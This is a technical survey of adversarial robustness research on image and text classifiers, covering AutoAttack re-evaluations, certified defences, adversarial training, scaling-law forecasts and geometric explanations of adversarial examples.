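Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from recent papers, most of them published at leading conferences. For all but one, accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. It fell by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and by more than 30 points for eight. One MNIST network's accuracy fell from a reported 64.25% to 0%. For the one exception, AutoAttack gave 52.84%, which was 0.03 points above the published figure, but that figure came from a PGD attack that used 180 restarts and much more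 computation. Croce and Hein also tested nine models that use randomness, and all nine scored lower than reported, seven by more than 10 points.

In some of these papers, researchers had tried to follow the evaluation guidelines that Carlini, Athalye and colleagues published in 2019. Advice to search hard for adversarial perturbations evidently wasn't enough when the people searching had also designed the defence. AutoAttack helps because everyone runs it with the same settings.

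*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack's changes at 8/255 are unrealistically strong, because simple detectors and people notice them almost every time. Being noticed matters for an attacker who has to stay hidden, but it doesn't invalidate the score as a measure of worst-case accuracy, because people can notice a change to a photograph and still see the same object in it.

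### Scores that AutoAttack gets wrong

AutoAttack also gives only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, and later attacks have lowered the measured accuracy of some networks on RobustBench. The ranking therefore lists the lowest known accuracy for each network beside its AutoAttack score. It generally excludes defences that use randomness, have zero gradients or run an optimisation loop on each input, because no standard attack tests them reliably.

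*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) adds a step to a network that has already had adversarial training. The step replaces each internal value with its average over the training set if the two are close. This is meant to block small variations that attackers exploit, but it also makes the gradient zero wherever a value is replaced, which is the same problem as with rounding.

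RobustBench lists one MeanSparse network at 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 73.71% for the same network without the MeanSparse step. Auto-PGD with BPDA reduced its accuracy to 73.10%, eliminating the apparent improvement. For another network, the MeanSparse step raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.07% to 72.08%, but Auto-PGD with BPDA reduced it to 68.94%.

The estimated accuracy of a network that uses differential equations fell further, from 71.28% to 64.20%. The additional attack on this network included adversarial examples found on the ordinary network its designers had built it from. The estimate for the k-winners-take-all network has now fallen to 7.40%, after 30 restarts of Square Attack and one of Auto-PGD.

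Plain adversarial training has held up much better. AutoAttack lowered the measured accuracy of the 2018 network in the table by three points in 2020, and RobustBench still listed 44.04% as the network's lowest known accuracy in April 2026. Researchers have attacked that network for years, so its true worst-case accuracy is probably not far below 44%, though this isn't proof.

Weaker tests are still common. Khan and colleagues describe AutoAttack's results for the 49 models, but they evaluate their own networks with the fast gradient sign method, PGD and an older attack by Carlini and Wagner. Their best MNIST network keeps about 52.9% accuracy under PGD at a limit of 0.20. They describe this robustness as empirical rather than certified, and AutoAttack might well lower the 52.9% figure.

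### Language models as testers

Designing a new attack for each unusual defence takes an expert's time, so researchers have begun to test whether language models can do it. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave language-model agents the paper and code for a defence and asked for images that defeat it. This is easy to score because a program can check whether the defended network misclassifies the images.

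The test includes 51 implementations of defences from 46 research papers. Although 211 suitable papers with public code were found, most of the code would not run after a few hours of effort. The test also includes 24 simplified defences from a self-study course.

An agent using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet defeated 75% of the course versions but only 13% of the research versions. The agent that did best on the research versions defeated 21% of them and 54% of the course versions. The course versions reimplement real defences in clean code, so working with messy research code seems to account for much of the difficulty. Giving the agents a published paper that explained how to break the defence did not help much.

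These results are from March 2025, and language models have become far better at programming since then, so the 21% is a poor guide to what agents could do at the end of 2026. If agents have become reliable at this task, tailored attacks could become as routine as AutoAttack, and more of the published scores would probably fall.

### Proving that there is no error

Interval bound propagation is the cheapest way to look for a certificate. It calculates a range that must contain each value in the network, one layer at a time, for all permitted inputs at once. For a weighted sum $a^\top x + b$, let $c$ be the midpoints of the input ranges and $r$ their half-widths. The sum must then lie between

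$$a^\top c + b - |a|^\top r \quad\text{and}\quad a^\top c + b + |a|^\top r,$$

where $|a|$ contains the weights without their signs. ReLU never decreases when its input rises, so it is enough to apply it to the two ends of the range.

In the tiny network, $x_1$ lies in $[0.9, 1.1]$ and $x_2$ in $[-0.1, 0.1]$. Both $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2$ have midpoint 1 and half-width 0.2, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ each lie in $[0.8, 1.2]$. Taking the smallest $h_1$ and the largest $h_2$ shows that the margin $h_1 - 0.5h_2$ is at least $0.8 - 0.5 \times 1.2 = 0.2$. Because the margin is always positive, no permitted input can cause an error, and the example has a certificate.

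Now change one weight so that the margin is $h_1 - 0.7h_2$:

| Margin | At the original input | Interval bound | True minimum | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $h_1 - 0.5h_2$ | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Robust and certified |
| $h_1 - 0.7h_2$ | 0.3 | −0.04 | 0.10 | Robust but uncertified |

The second network is also right on every permitted input, but the interval bound fails to prove it. The bound combines $h_1 = 0.8$, which requires $x_1 = 0.9$, with $h_2 = 1.2$, which requires $x_1 = 1.1$, and no single input has both values of $x_1$. Interval bounds keep a range for each value but don't record how the values depend on one another.

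Splitting the problem recovers some of this information. If $x_1$ lies in $[0.9, 1.0]$, then $h_1$ is at least 0.8 and $h_2$ at most 1.1, so the margin is at least 0.03. If $x_1$ lies in $[1.0, 1.1]$, then $h_1$ is at least 0.9 and $h_2$ at most 1.2, so the margin is at least 0.06. Both lower bounds are positive, so the second network now has a certificate too.

Branch and bound is based on this idea. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) describes it as the usual method for complete verifiers, which are programs that can in principle settle every case. These verifiers combine it with tighter bounds than plain intervals. However, each round of splitting can double the number of pieces, so thirty rounds could produce a billion, and running time can grow exponentially with network size.

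For many robust networks, proving robustness with a verifier takes too long to be useful. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) adversarially trained a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 41.99%. They then ran a leading verifier for up to 1,000 seconds per image, and it could not prove the network robust on any of the first ten. They list the network's certified accuracy as about 0%. This extrapolates from ten images, but there is no sign that the verifier could certify many of the others.

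Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking* that robustness and certifiability are separate properties. A network can be hard to fool even if no one can prove it. A linear classifier is always easy to certify, because a simple formula gives the distance from an input to the decision boundary, but that distance may be tiny.

### When the two bounds meet

Certificates are far more informative for networks whose training kept the intervals narrow. For synonym swaps, Jia and colleagues start from the smallest box that contains the vectors of all the allowed words at each position, then pass the boxes through the network. Their results for the CNN on IMDB show how much the training matters:

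| Training | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under the genetic attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| With random synonym swaps added | 0.3% | 35.2% |
| To keep interval bounds tight | 74.2% | 75.0% |

In the last row, the true worst-case accuracy must lie between 74.2% and 75.0%, so the genetic attack missed very little on that network. It may have missed much more on the network in the second row, where the true value could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%. The certificates for 1,000 reviews took five seconds to compute, while the attack took more than three hours.

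One image network on RobustBench has even closer bounds. At 8/255 its certified accuracy is 32.24% and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its robustness is undecided on about 40 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. But its accuracy on unmodified images is only 44.73%.

Some designers instead limit how fast the network's scores can change, which makes certificates very cheap. If the list of scores never changes by more than $L$ times the Euclidean length of the change to the input, no change shorter than

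$$\frac{\text{highest score} - \text{second-highest score}}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

can alter the answer. $L$ is called a Lipschitz constant. With $L = 1$ and top scores of 0.9 and 0.2, the answer is safe against any change shorter than about 0.49. Brau and colleagues point out that this takes only one run of the network. It works well only if the designers build the network to have a small, known $L$, since the estimate for an ordinary network is usually so large that the certificates are useless.

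### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can give certificates for large networks without examining their internal calculations. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, runs the network on each and returns the most common answer. The certificate applies to this vote, not to the original network. If the network assigns a share $p > 1/2$ of all possible noisy copies to one class, no change to the input shorter than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ in Euclidean length can change the winning class, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. This is the earlier formula for the distance to a flat boundary, with $1 - p$ as the error rate, so a share of 99.9% again gives $3.09\sigma$.

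The tester can only estimate $p$ from a sample, so the guarantee is probabilistic. If the tester uses a cautious lower estimate of $p$, the certificate is valid with probability at least $1 - \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is a small number the tester chooses. Certification takes a lot of computing. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) uses 100,000 noisy copies to certify each CIFAR-10 image, which takes about two minutes at 825 images a second on one A100 processor.

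Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, apply the same idea to text by hiding random words instead of adding noise. If the hidden words include all the ones an attacker changed, the classifier sees the same text as before the attack. Suppose a news item has 40 words, each copy leaves four visible, and the attacker changes five. At least one changed word is visible in about 43% of copies. If the winning class originally had more than 93% of the vote, it must keep more than half after the attack.

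This approach certified more than half of the texts in a news-topic dataset against changes to any five words, and more than half of those in SST-2 against changes to any two. It doesn't need a list of synonyms, and typos count as changed words. However, the threshold behind these results is less demanding than the one in this example, and is based on an estimate that averages over random word positions. An attacker would choose the positions, so the guarantee is less secure than its stated probability suggests.

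### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

Recent certified results depend heavily on the size and type of change. In this table, AD-CERT is Melis and colleagues' method for training a network to be both robust and easy to certify. SortNet is a network with a small, known Lipschitz constant. *LipNeXt* (2026) also controls the Lipschitz constant, in networks that can have a billion or more parameters.

| Network | Permitted change | Standard accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
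| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AD-CERT | 2/255 per value | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| AD-CERT | 8/255 per value | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| SortNet | 8/255 per value | 54.84% | not given | 40.39% |
| LipNeXt | Euclidean length 36/255 | 92.7% | not given | 81.7% |

SortNet has the highest certified accuracy at 8/255 in the comparison that Melis and colleagues published in June 2026. But *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) reported a slightly higher figure, 41.78%, after adding artificially generated images to the training data.

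The 81.7% for LipNeXt is for a much smaller neighbourhood. Changing all 3,072 values in an image by 8/255 gives a Euclidean length about twelve times the LipNeXt limit. In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), another network, BRONet-L, has a certified accuracy of 70.6% for changes with a Euclidean length of up to 36/255, but an attack that may change each value by up to 8/255 reduces its accuracy to 21.0%.

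At 8/255 per value, the best accuracy under attack is above 73%, and the best certified accuracy is more than 30 points lower. Either attacks miss many errors in the highest-scoring networks, or networks that are easy to certify are less robust. The second explanation accounts for at least part of the gap. AD-CERT's two bounds at 8/255 are less than one point apart, so its low certified accuracy comes almost entirely from real errors, not failed proofs. Its standard accuracy is also about 20 points below that of the adversarially trained network of the same design. The only evidence for the accuracies above 73% is that attacks have so far failed to find more errors.

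## How close training has come to 100%

Nearly all the high scores on RobustBench come from adversarial training, which attacks the network during training and teaches it to label the perturbed inputs correctly. On CIFAR-10, this has raised worst-case accuracy from about zero to 73.71%. Gradient attacks work badly on text, so researchers in that field have relied more on two other methods. One trains the model on a bound that covers the whole neighbourhood. The other simplifies the input so that most of the neighbourhood is reduced to a few sentences.

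### Training on the worst variant an attack finds

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss on the training examples small. Adversarial training replaces each example's loss with the largest loss in its neighbourhood:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\Big[\max_{x'\in N(x)} L(x',y;\theta)\Big].$$

This is close to maximising worst-case accuracy, except that $L$ is usually cross-entropy, because a score of 0 or 1 doesn't change smoothly with the parameters and so provides no useful gradient for training. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training uses an attack to approximate it.

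The CIFAR-10 record belongs to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), who describe their method in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. One step of their training goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images and move each to a random point within 8/255 of the original.
2. Run ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) on each image, with a step size of 2/255. The network's parameters stay fixed during this search.
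3. Run the network on the original and the altered images. Compute a loss that combines its error on the originals with a penalty, weighted by five, for answering differently on the altered copies.
4. Change the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers this loss, then discard the altered images. The network has changed, so the next step needs a new attack.

The combined loss in step 3, called TRADES, comes from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. Its weight lets the designer choose how much standard accuracy to give up.

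The two-input network from the previous section shows the effect of one update, using the plain objective instead of TRADES. With the margin $h_1 - 0.7h_2$, the attack moves the input from $(1, 0)$ to $(0.9, 0.1)$, where the margin is 0.10. Suppose training adjusts the weights 1 and −0.7 using the loss $\log(1 + e^{-\text{margin}})$ and a step size of 0.1. One update changes the weights to about 1.04 and −0.65, which raises the smallest margin in the neighbourhood from 0.10 to 0.18.

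This searching takes a lot of computation. An ordinary training step takes about as much as running the network three times, while Bartoldson and colleagues count the equivalent of 27 runs for each of theirs, 20 of them for the ten PGD steps. The method also doesn't guarantee robustness, because the network learns only from the variants that the attack finds.

### Training on a bound

Jia and colleagues ruled out adversarial training for synonym swaps, because running a search over word combinations at every training step would have been too slow. They trained on interval bounds instead:

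$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \big[(1-\kappa)\,L(x,y;\theta) + \kappa\,U(x,y;\theta)\big].$$

$U$ is an upper limit on the loss over the whole neighbourhood, which interval bound propagation calculates without any search, and $\kappa$ sets how much it counts. In the two-input network, adversarial training would use the margin of 0.10, which a permitted input produces, while interval training would use the bound of −0.04, which no permitted input produces. Interval training therefore pushes the network towards weights that keep the intervals narrow, as well as towards robustness.

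Jia and colleagues began training with small intervals around each word and widened them gradually. Using the full intervals from the start lowered the certified accuracy of their convolutional network (CNN) by five points. They also trained the network to transform its word vectors so that synonyms fitted into a tight box. Without this step, no CNN exceeded 52.2% certified accuracy on their development data.

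On IMDB, the 2019 CNN from the previous section has a worst-case accuracy between 74.2% and 75.0%. On SNLI, a word-summing network from the same paper reached 75.0% accuracy under attack, up from 40.5%, with a certified accuracy of 72.7%.

In 92% of the ordinary CNN's failures, it had given the correct class a probability above 70% before the attack, compared with only 14% for the CNN trained on bounds. Attacks on the CNN trained on bounds either succeeded by changing a couple of words or failed, so training had nearly eliminated the errors that needed many swaps at once.

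Training on bounds lowered standard accuracy from 89% to 81% on IMDB and from 83% to 79% on SNLI. The CNN trained this way got only 86% of its training reviews right, a smaller share than the ordinary CNN got right on new reviews, and making it larger didn't help.

### Giving typos the same encoding

To handle typos, Jones and colleagues put an encoding function in front of BERT without changing its design. The function replaces every word, misspelt or not, with a representative word. If all permitted misspellings of a sentence produce the same encoded sentence, BERT receives the same input and must give the same answer.

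One defence against typos starts with 100,000 common words and links any two that a single typo can turn into the same string. "At" and "aunt" are linked because both can become "aut". The simplest encoding gives every word in a linked group the same representative, but a group can include words that are linked only through other words. "At" and "about" share no typo, but each shares one with "abet", so all three end up in the same group and the classifier can't tell them apart.

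A second version balances two goals. Stability means that a word's typos lead to few different representatives:

$$\text{stability} = -\sum_{w} \rho(w)\,|B(w)|,$$

where $\rho(w)$ is how often the word $w$ occurs and $B(w)$ is the set of representatives that its typos can lead to. Fidelity means that common words keep separate representatives, so that the encoded text still carries enough information for the task. Merging everything would give perfect stability and a useless classifier. The program starts with each word on its own and keeps merging groups as long as a weighted sum of the two scores improves. A misspelling that could have come from several words goes with the most frequent one, so "aet" counts as "at" and not "abet".

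The perturbed versions of most sentences have so few possible encodings between them that a program can run BERT on every one. On SST-2, 66% of sentences have exactly one. Jones and colleagues could therefore compute worst-case accuracy exactly, even though the average SST-2 neighbourhood has $10^{97}$ members. Over six tasks, the encoded system's worst-case accuracy averaged 71.3%, while ordinary BERT scored 6.6% under a limited search. The same kind of search gave the encoded system 73.4%, which overstated its worst-case accuracy by about two points.

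Standard accuracy fell by 10.1 points, to 76.1%. Worst-case accuracy on RTE, a task with two possible answers, was below the average at 49.8%, about what a model would get by giving the same answer every time.

Encodings work best when the permitted changes divide words into separate groups. Jones and colleagues also tested an attacker who may put a word's inner letters in any order. Reordering keeps the first letter, the last letter and the set of inner letters the same, so giving all words that share these a single code loses little. Worst-case accuracy was 81.4%. Synonyms don't form separate groups, because chains of them connect "good" to "bad". Jones and colleagues say that their framework extends easily to synonyms, but it would have to break up those chains without losing much stability, which looks hard.

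### Text results since 2020

Later scores for synonym swaps on IMDB are not much higher than 75%, as far as one can compare them. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports a certified accuracy of 76.45%. In the same paper, interval training on BERT gave no usable result because the intervals grow exponentially with the number of layers.

Two more recent papers report much higher accuracy, but the results table in the second, *S-GBT*, lists both papers' figures as accuracy under a single attack, which proves nothing about the rest of the neighbourhood. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, train networks so that their output changes slowly as the word vectors change, and report 84.3% "certified robust accuracy" on IMDB. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, also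 limit curvature, meaning how quickly that rate of change varies, and report 90.7% on questions from Yahoo! Answers.

Bouri and colleagues also measure accuracy under attack only on the examples that the model first got right. Their recurrent network has 88.4% standard accuracy on IMDB and keeps 85.6% of its correct answers under the most damaging of three attacks, so it still classifies about 76% of all reviews correctly. That is close to the 2019 figure, but the network has higher standard accuracy and its result has no certificate. Two of the three attacks also take their synonyms from different sources than Jia and colleagues did.

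On Yahoo, the ranking could reverse depending on which questions the scores count. The CNN behind the 90.7% has a standard accuracy of only 63.3%. Its lowest score under the three attacks is 88.6% of the questions it first answered correctly, or about 56% of all questions. The 2025 method's lowest score in the same table is 66.1%. If that score also counts only questions first answered correctly, it equals 48% of all questions, and the newer method used for the CNN is ahead. However, every older method in the table scores below its own standard accuracy, which would be natural if those scores counted all questions. In that case, the 2025 method is ahead by ten points.

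Other researchers have used neighbourhoods that limit how many edits an attacker can make. *CluCERT* (2025) certifies language-model classifiers against the replacement of a limited number of words, using the same counting argument as random masking. *AdaptDel* (2025) certifies against a limited edit distance by deleting random parts of the text, at a rate that depends on the text's length. The 2019 and 2020 tests instead let an attacker change every word but restricted what each word could become, so a score on one kind of neighbourhood can't replace a score on the other.

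### The image records

The CIFAR-10 test has stayed the same, so its history is easier to follow. These are the main steps on RobustBench at 8/255 (7.9/255 for the second row), with the lowest known accuracy for each network:

| Year | What was new | Standard accuracy | Under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | Training on PGD attacks | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | The TRADES loss | 84.92% | 53.08% |
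| 2019 | Extra unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | A much larger network, with extra photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | More effective data augmentation | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 50 million generated images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated images and a larger network | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Robust accuracy rose by more than 20 points in the first two years and by about eight in the next four. Much of the later progress came from image generators, which can supply far more training pictures than the 50,000 in CIFAR-10. The record network has 366 million parameters and was trained on 500 million examples, counting repeats.

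The 73.71% was still the top entry in April 2026. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a July 2026 comparison of robust and ordinary networks, notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024. RobustBench doesn't cover every network, so a better one may exist.

Scores are lower on datasets with more classes than CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 has pictures of the same size in 100 classes, and the leader on RobustBench scores 42.66% at the same limit. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and a limit of 4/255, the leader in Bunzel's comparison is a MeanSparse network with an AutoAttack score of 62.12%. That score may overstate its robustness, because an attack designed for MeanSparse lowered the method's scores on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 score fell from 44.78% to 42.25%.

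An example counts as a failure if the model gets the original wrong or if it gets only some variant wrong. Separating these two cases shows where each system falls short of 100%:

| System | Wrong on the original | Wrong only on a variant | Correct throughout, as far as tests show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMDB, synonyms (2019) | 19% | 6% | 75% |
| Six text tasks, typos (2020) | 24% | 5% | 71% |
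| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 6% | 20% | 74% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 25% | 33% | 43% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 21% | 17% | 62% |

The text systems and the CIFAR-10 record have similar total error rates for different reasons. Most of the text systems' errors are ordinary mistakes, some caused by their robust training or encoding, and perturbations add only five or six points. The CIFAR-10 network makes few ordinary mistakes, but attacks still make about a fifth of its answers wrong.

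### Would more computing power be enough?

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether larger networks and more data could close the gap. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality, then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images. With their fitted values, it is

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}.$$

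$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training images. $F$ is the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far the statistics of the generated images are from those of real ones. A perfect generator would have $F = 0$, and the best one in the study had $F = 1.65$. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. The third sets a minimum that only better images can lower, and it would still be 0.48 with perfect images.

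A straight line fitted to their results converts loss to accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L.$$

For the record network, with $F$ taken as 1.65, the three terms are about 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561. They add up to 0.695, which gives an accuracy of 73.7%. The formula predicts accuracy under PGD, which is usually about a point higher than under AutoAttack, so its result is roughly one point too low here. With an unlimited network and unlimited images of the same quality, the first two terms would fall to zero and accuracy would reach about 84%. Perfect images would raise that to about 90%, the predicted plateau.

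Progress towards the plateau is slow. One training run takes about $7822ND$ arithmetic operations. If the designer divides these in the best way between network size and data, and the images are perfect, the formula gives:

| Operations | Predicted accuracy under PGD |
| --- | --- |
| $10^{21}$ | 78% |
| $10^{24}$ | 84% |
| $10^{27}$ | 87% |
| $10^{30}$ | 89% |

Each tenfold increase in computation removes only about 24% of the loss above the floor. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance, which they put at about 90% in a small study, would take roughly $10^{30}$ operations. This is about 700 million times the computation used for the record, and would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024. The estimate is very sensitive to small errors because the human score lies almost exactly where the curve flattens out.

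The formula has worked for short-range predictions. It indicated that the previous record-holder was too large for its training budget. A network with less than a third as many parameters, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, then scored 71.59%, compared with the earlier network's 70.69%.

Extrapolating to $10^{30}$ operations is much riskier. The best split of that compute would be a network with nearly 3 trillion parameters trained on about 45 trillion images, thousands of times larger than anything in the experiments. The extrapolation also assumes a perfect image generator and the same training method throughout. A more efficient method would change the fitted numbers. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that progress needs better algorithms and network designs more than scale.

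The conversion from loss to accuracy is uncertain too. A straight line would give 126% accuracy at zero loss, so the relationship must bend somewhere, but nobody has observed networks close enough to the plateau to know where.

The most doubtful assumption is that the loss has a floor. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a simpler power law with no floor to data from one of their better generators. At $10^{25}$ operations it predicts a loss of 0.50, which is below the main formula's minimum of 0.56 for that data. A third formula, with a floor, predicts that accuracy for perfect images will plateau at about 87%. The experiments therefore support slow progress much better than they support a limit at 90%. The main independent evidence for the limit is the human study, in which people also failed on about a tenth of the attacked images.

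### The cost in standard accuracy

A network's standard accuracy doesn't show how much robust training cost it, because the reader also needs to know how a similar network does without that training. Bunzel collected this comparison for 186 networks on RobustBench. The average losses, in percentage points, were:

| Test | Same or similar design | Same design only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
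| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 0.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The losses are larger when the comparison is with the best ordinary classifier of any design, at 12.0 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 17.9 on ImageNet. These losses partly reflect better designs, so the matched figures are fairer. About half of the matched figures use a related design because nobody had published an ordinary score for the exact one, but every match on ImageNet is exact.

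These averages include networks from as far back as 2018, and the newest ones lose less accuracy. The CIFAR-10 record-holder scores 93.68%, less than two points below the 95.34% that Bunzel uses as the ordinary score for a similar network. But this gap may understate the loss, because the robust network was trained on hundreds of millions of generated images, and an ordinary network trained on the same images might have scored higher than 95.34%.

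Combining a robust classifier with an ordinary one can recover some of the lost standard accuracy. According to RobustBench, one such combination, MixedNUTS, has 83.08% standard accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 41.80% accuracy under attack. The top-ranked model has 75.22% and 42.66%, so MixedNUTS is almost eight points higher in standard accuracy and less than one point lower under attack.

Weakening the attack on some training images may also help. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and found the training images that an attack could make it misclassify with a tenth of the usual limit. Weakening the training attack on those images barely changed the network's robustness, and a suitable reduction improved its standard accuracy. Weakening the attack on all the other images made the network much less robust. At least part of the usual loss in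 standard accuracy therefore comes from attacking images near the decision boundary at full strength, which adds almost no robustness.

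## Explanations of the remaining errors

The best CIFAR-10 network fails on about a quarter of the test images, and it classifies most of those correctly until an attack changes them. Researchers have blamed geometry, too little data, too few parameters and the kinds of patterns networks learn. These explanations all hold only if a better classifier is possible, so it makes sense to check that first.

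### Can a perfect classifier exist?

No classifier can score 100% if an attacker can turn two test examples with different labels into the same input. Suppose the task is to decide whether "A cat is asleep in the garden" implies a second sentence. It implies "A cat is outdoors" but not "A cot is outdoors". If the attacker may replace an inner letter with any other, both sentences can become "A cxt is outdoors". A classifier gives that string one answer, which is wrong for one of the two examples.

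The $\ell_\infty$ neighbourhoods of two images overlap exactly when no pixel value differs by more than $2\varepsilon$, because the image halfway between them is then within $\varepsilon$ of both. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how close differently labelled images come in four datasets, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of the ImageNet classes).

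| Dataset | Usual limit ε | Neighbourhoods overlap within 2ε | Closest training images with different labels | Closest test and training images with different labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images with different labels differ by 54 brightness steps in at least one value, while their neighbourhoods would overlap only at a difference of 16 or less. Before measuring this, Yang and colleagues excluded a few bad examples, such as duplicate images labelled "cat" in one copy and "dog" in the other.

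They also prove that a perfect classifier exists whenever the classes are at least $2r$ apart and the attacker can move an input by less than $r$. The classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class. After the attack, an input is still less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other.

A network can represent a classifier that is accurate both with and without attack, at least for the test images. When Yang and colleagues trained a standard design on the CIFAR-10 test set itself, it scored 100.00% on the unmodified images and 99.99% under attack.

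The separation between classes is weaker evidence than it looks. In a side experiment, the researchers gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels and measured again. The smallest distances fell to 0.125 and 0.098, which are still above 0.062. A perfect robust classifier therefore exists even for CIFAR-10 with meaningless labels, which nobody could learn to predict for new images. Separation shows that 100% is possible on these images, but not that any method could reach it from the training data. The nearest-class rule requires every image that belongs to each class. With only the training images, it amounts to finding the one with the most similar pixels, which is a poor way to recognise objects.

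In practice, much of the loss in accuracy appears between training and test images. Under attack, one adversarially trained network classified about 93% of its CIFAR-10 training images correctly, but only 43.5% of the test images. For another training method, dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed this gap from 43 percentage points to 26. Most of the narrowing came from lower accuracy on the training images, and accuracy under attack on the test images rose by less than four points.

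### Small error regions in high dimensions

According to one family of explanations, even a tiny region of errors must lie close to most inputs when inputs have many dimensions. Gilmer and colleagues studied this in 2018 with points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. The classifier had to identify which sphere a point was on, and the point's distance from the centre is enough to determine this.

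"Adversarial Spheres" describes a network trained on 50 million points to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies on. The network made no errors on 20 million new points, but a gradient search that stayed on the inner sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Their theorem explains why errors are so close. Among all error regions of a given size, a round cap is on average the furthest from the rest of the sphere. In three dimensions, a cap that covers 1% of the sphere begins at a height of 0.98, right up near the pole. In 500 dimensions it begins at a height of about 0.10, and nearly all points on the sphere lie close to the equator. The largest possible average distance to an error is roughly

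$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $\mu$ is the error rate and $d$ the number of dimensions. Even an error rate of one in a million allows only about 0.21.

The bound disappears if the classifier makes no errors, so we also need to explain why training leaves a few. A simpler network in the same study helps explain this. It compares the sum $\sum_i \alpha_i z_i^2$ with 1, where the $z_i$ are the input's coordinates after a rotation and the $\alpha_i$ are learned. It classifies every point correctly only if every $\alpha_i$ lies between about 0.59 and 1. But a typical point on the inner sphere has its length spread over all 500 coordinates, so the sum is close to the average of the $\alpha_i$, and the other values offset those outside the range. An attacker raises the sum above 1 by moving the point towards an axis where $\alpha_i$ is greater than 1.

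After training on a million points, more than 300 of the 500 values were outside the range, yet the estimated error rate was at most about one in 100 billion. Gilmer and colleagues then started a network with perfect values and trained it. The average loss fell, but within 1,000 steps an attack could find errors. Ordinary training does little to correct errors this rare, because they barely affect the average loss.

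Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extend the geometric argument to images, treated as points in a cube with every pixel value between 0 and 1. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half the cube, and let $U$ be the highest density of that class relative to an even spread. A random example of the class is then misclassified, or has an error within Euclidean distance $\varepsilon$, with probability at least

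$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

If the class fills the cube evenly, $U = 1$, and the probability at $\varepsilon = 1$ is at least 99.97%. The proof again depends on how fast a region grows when one adds every point within a short distance of it.

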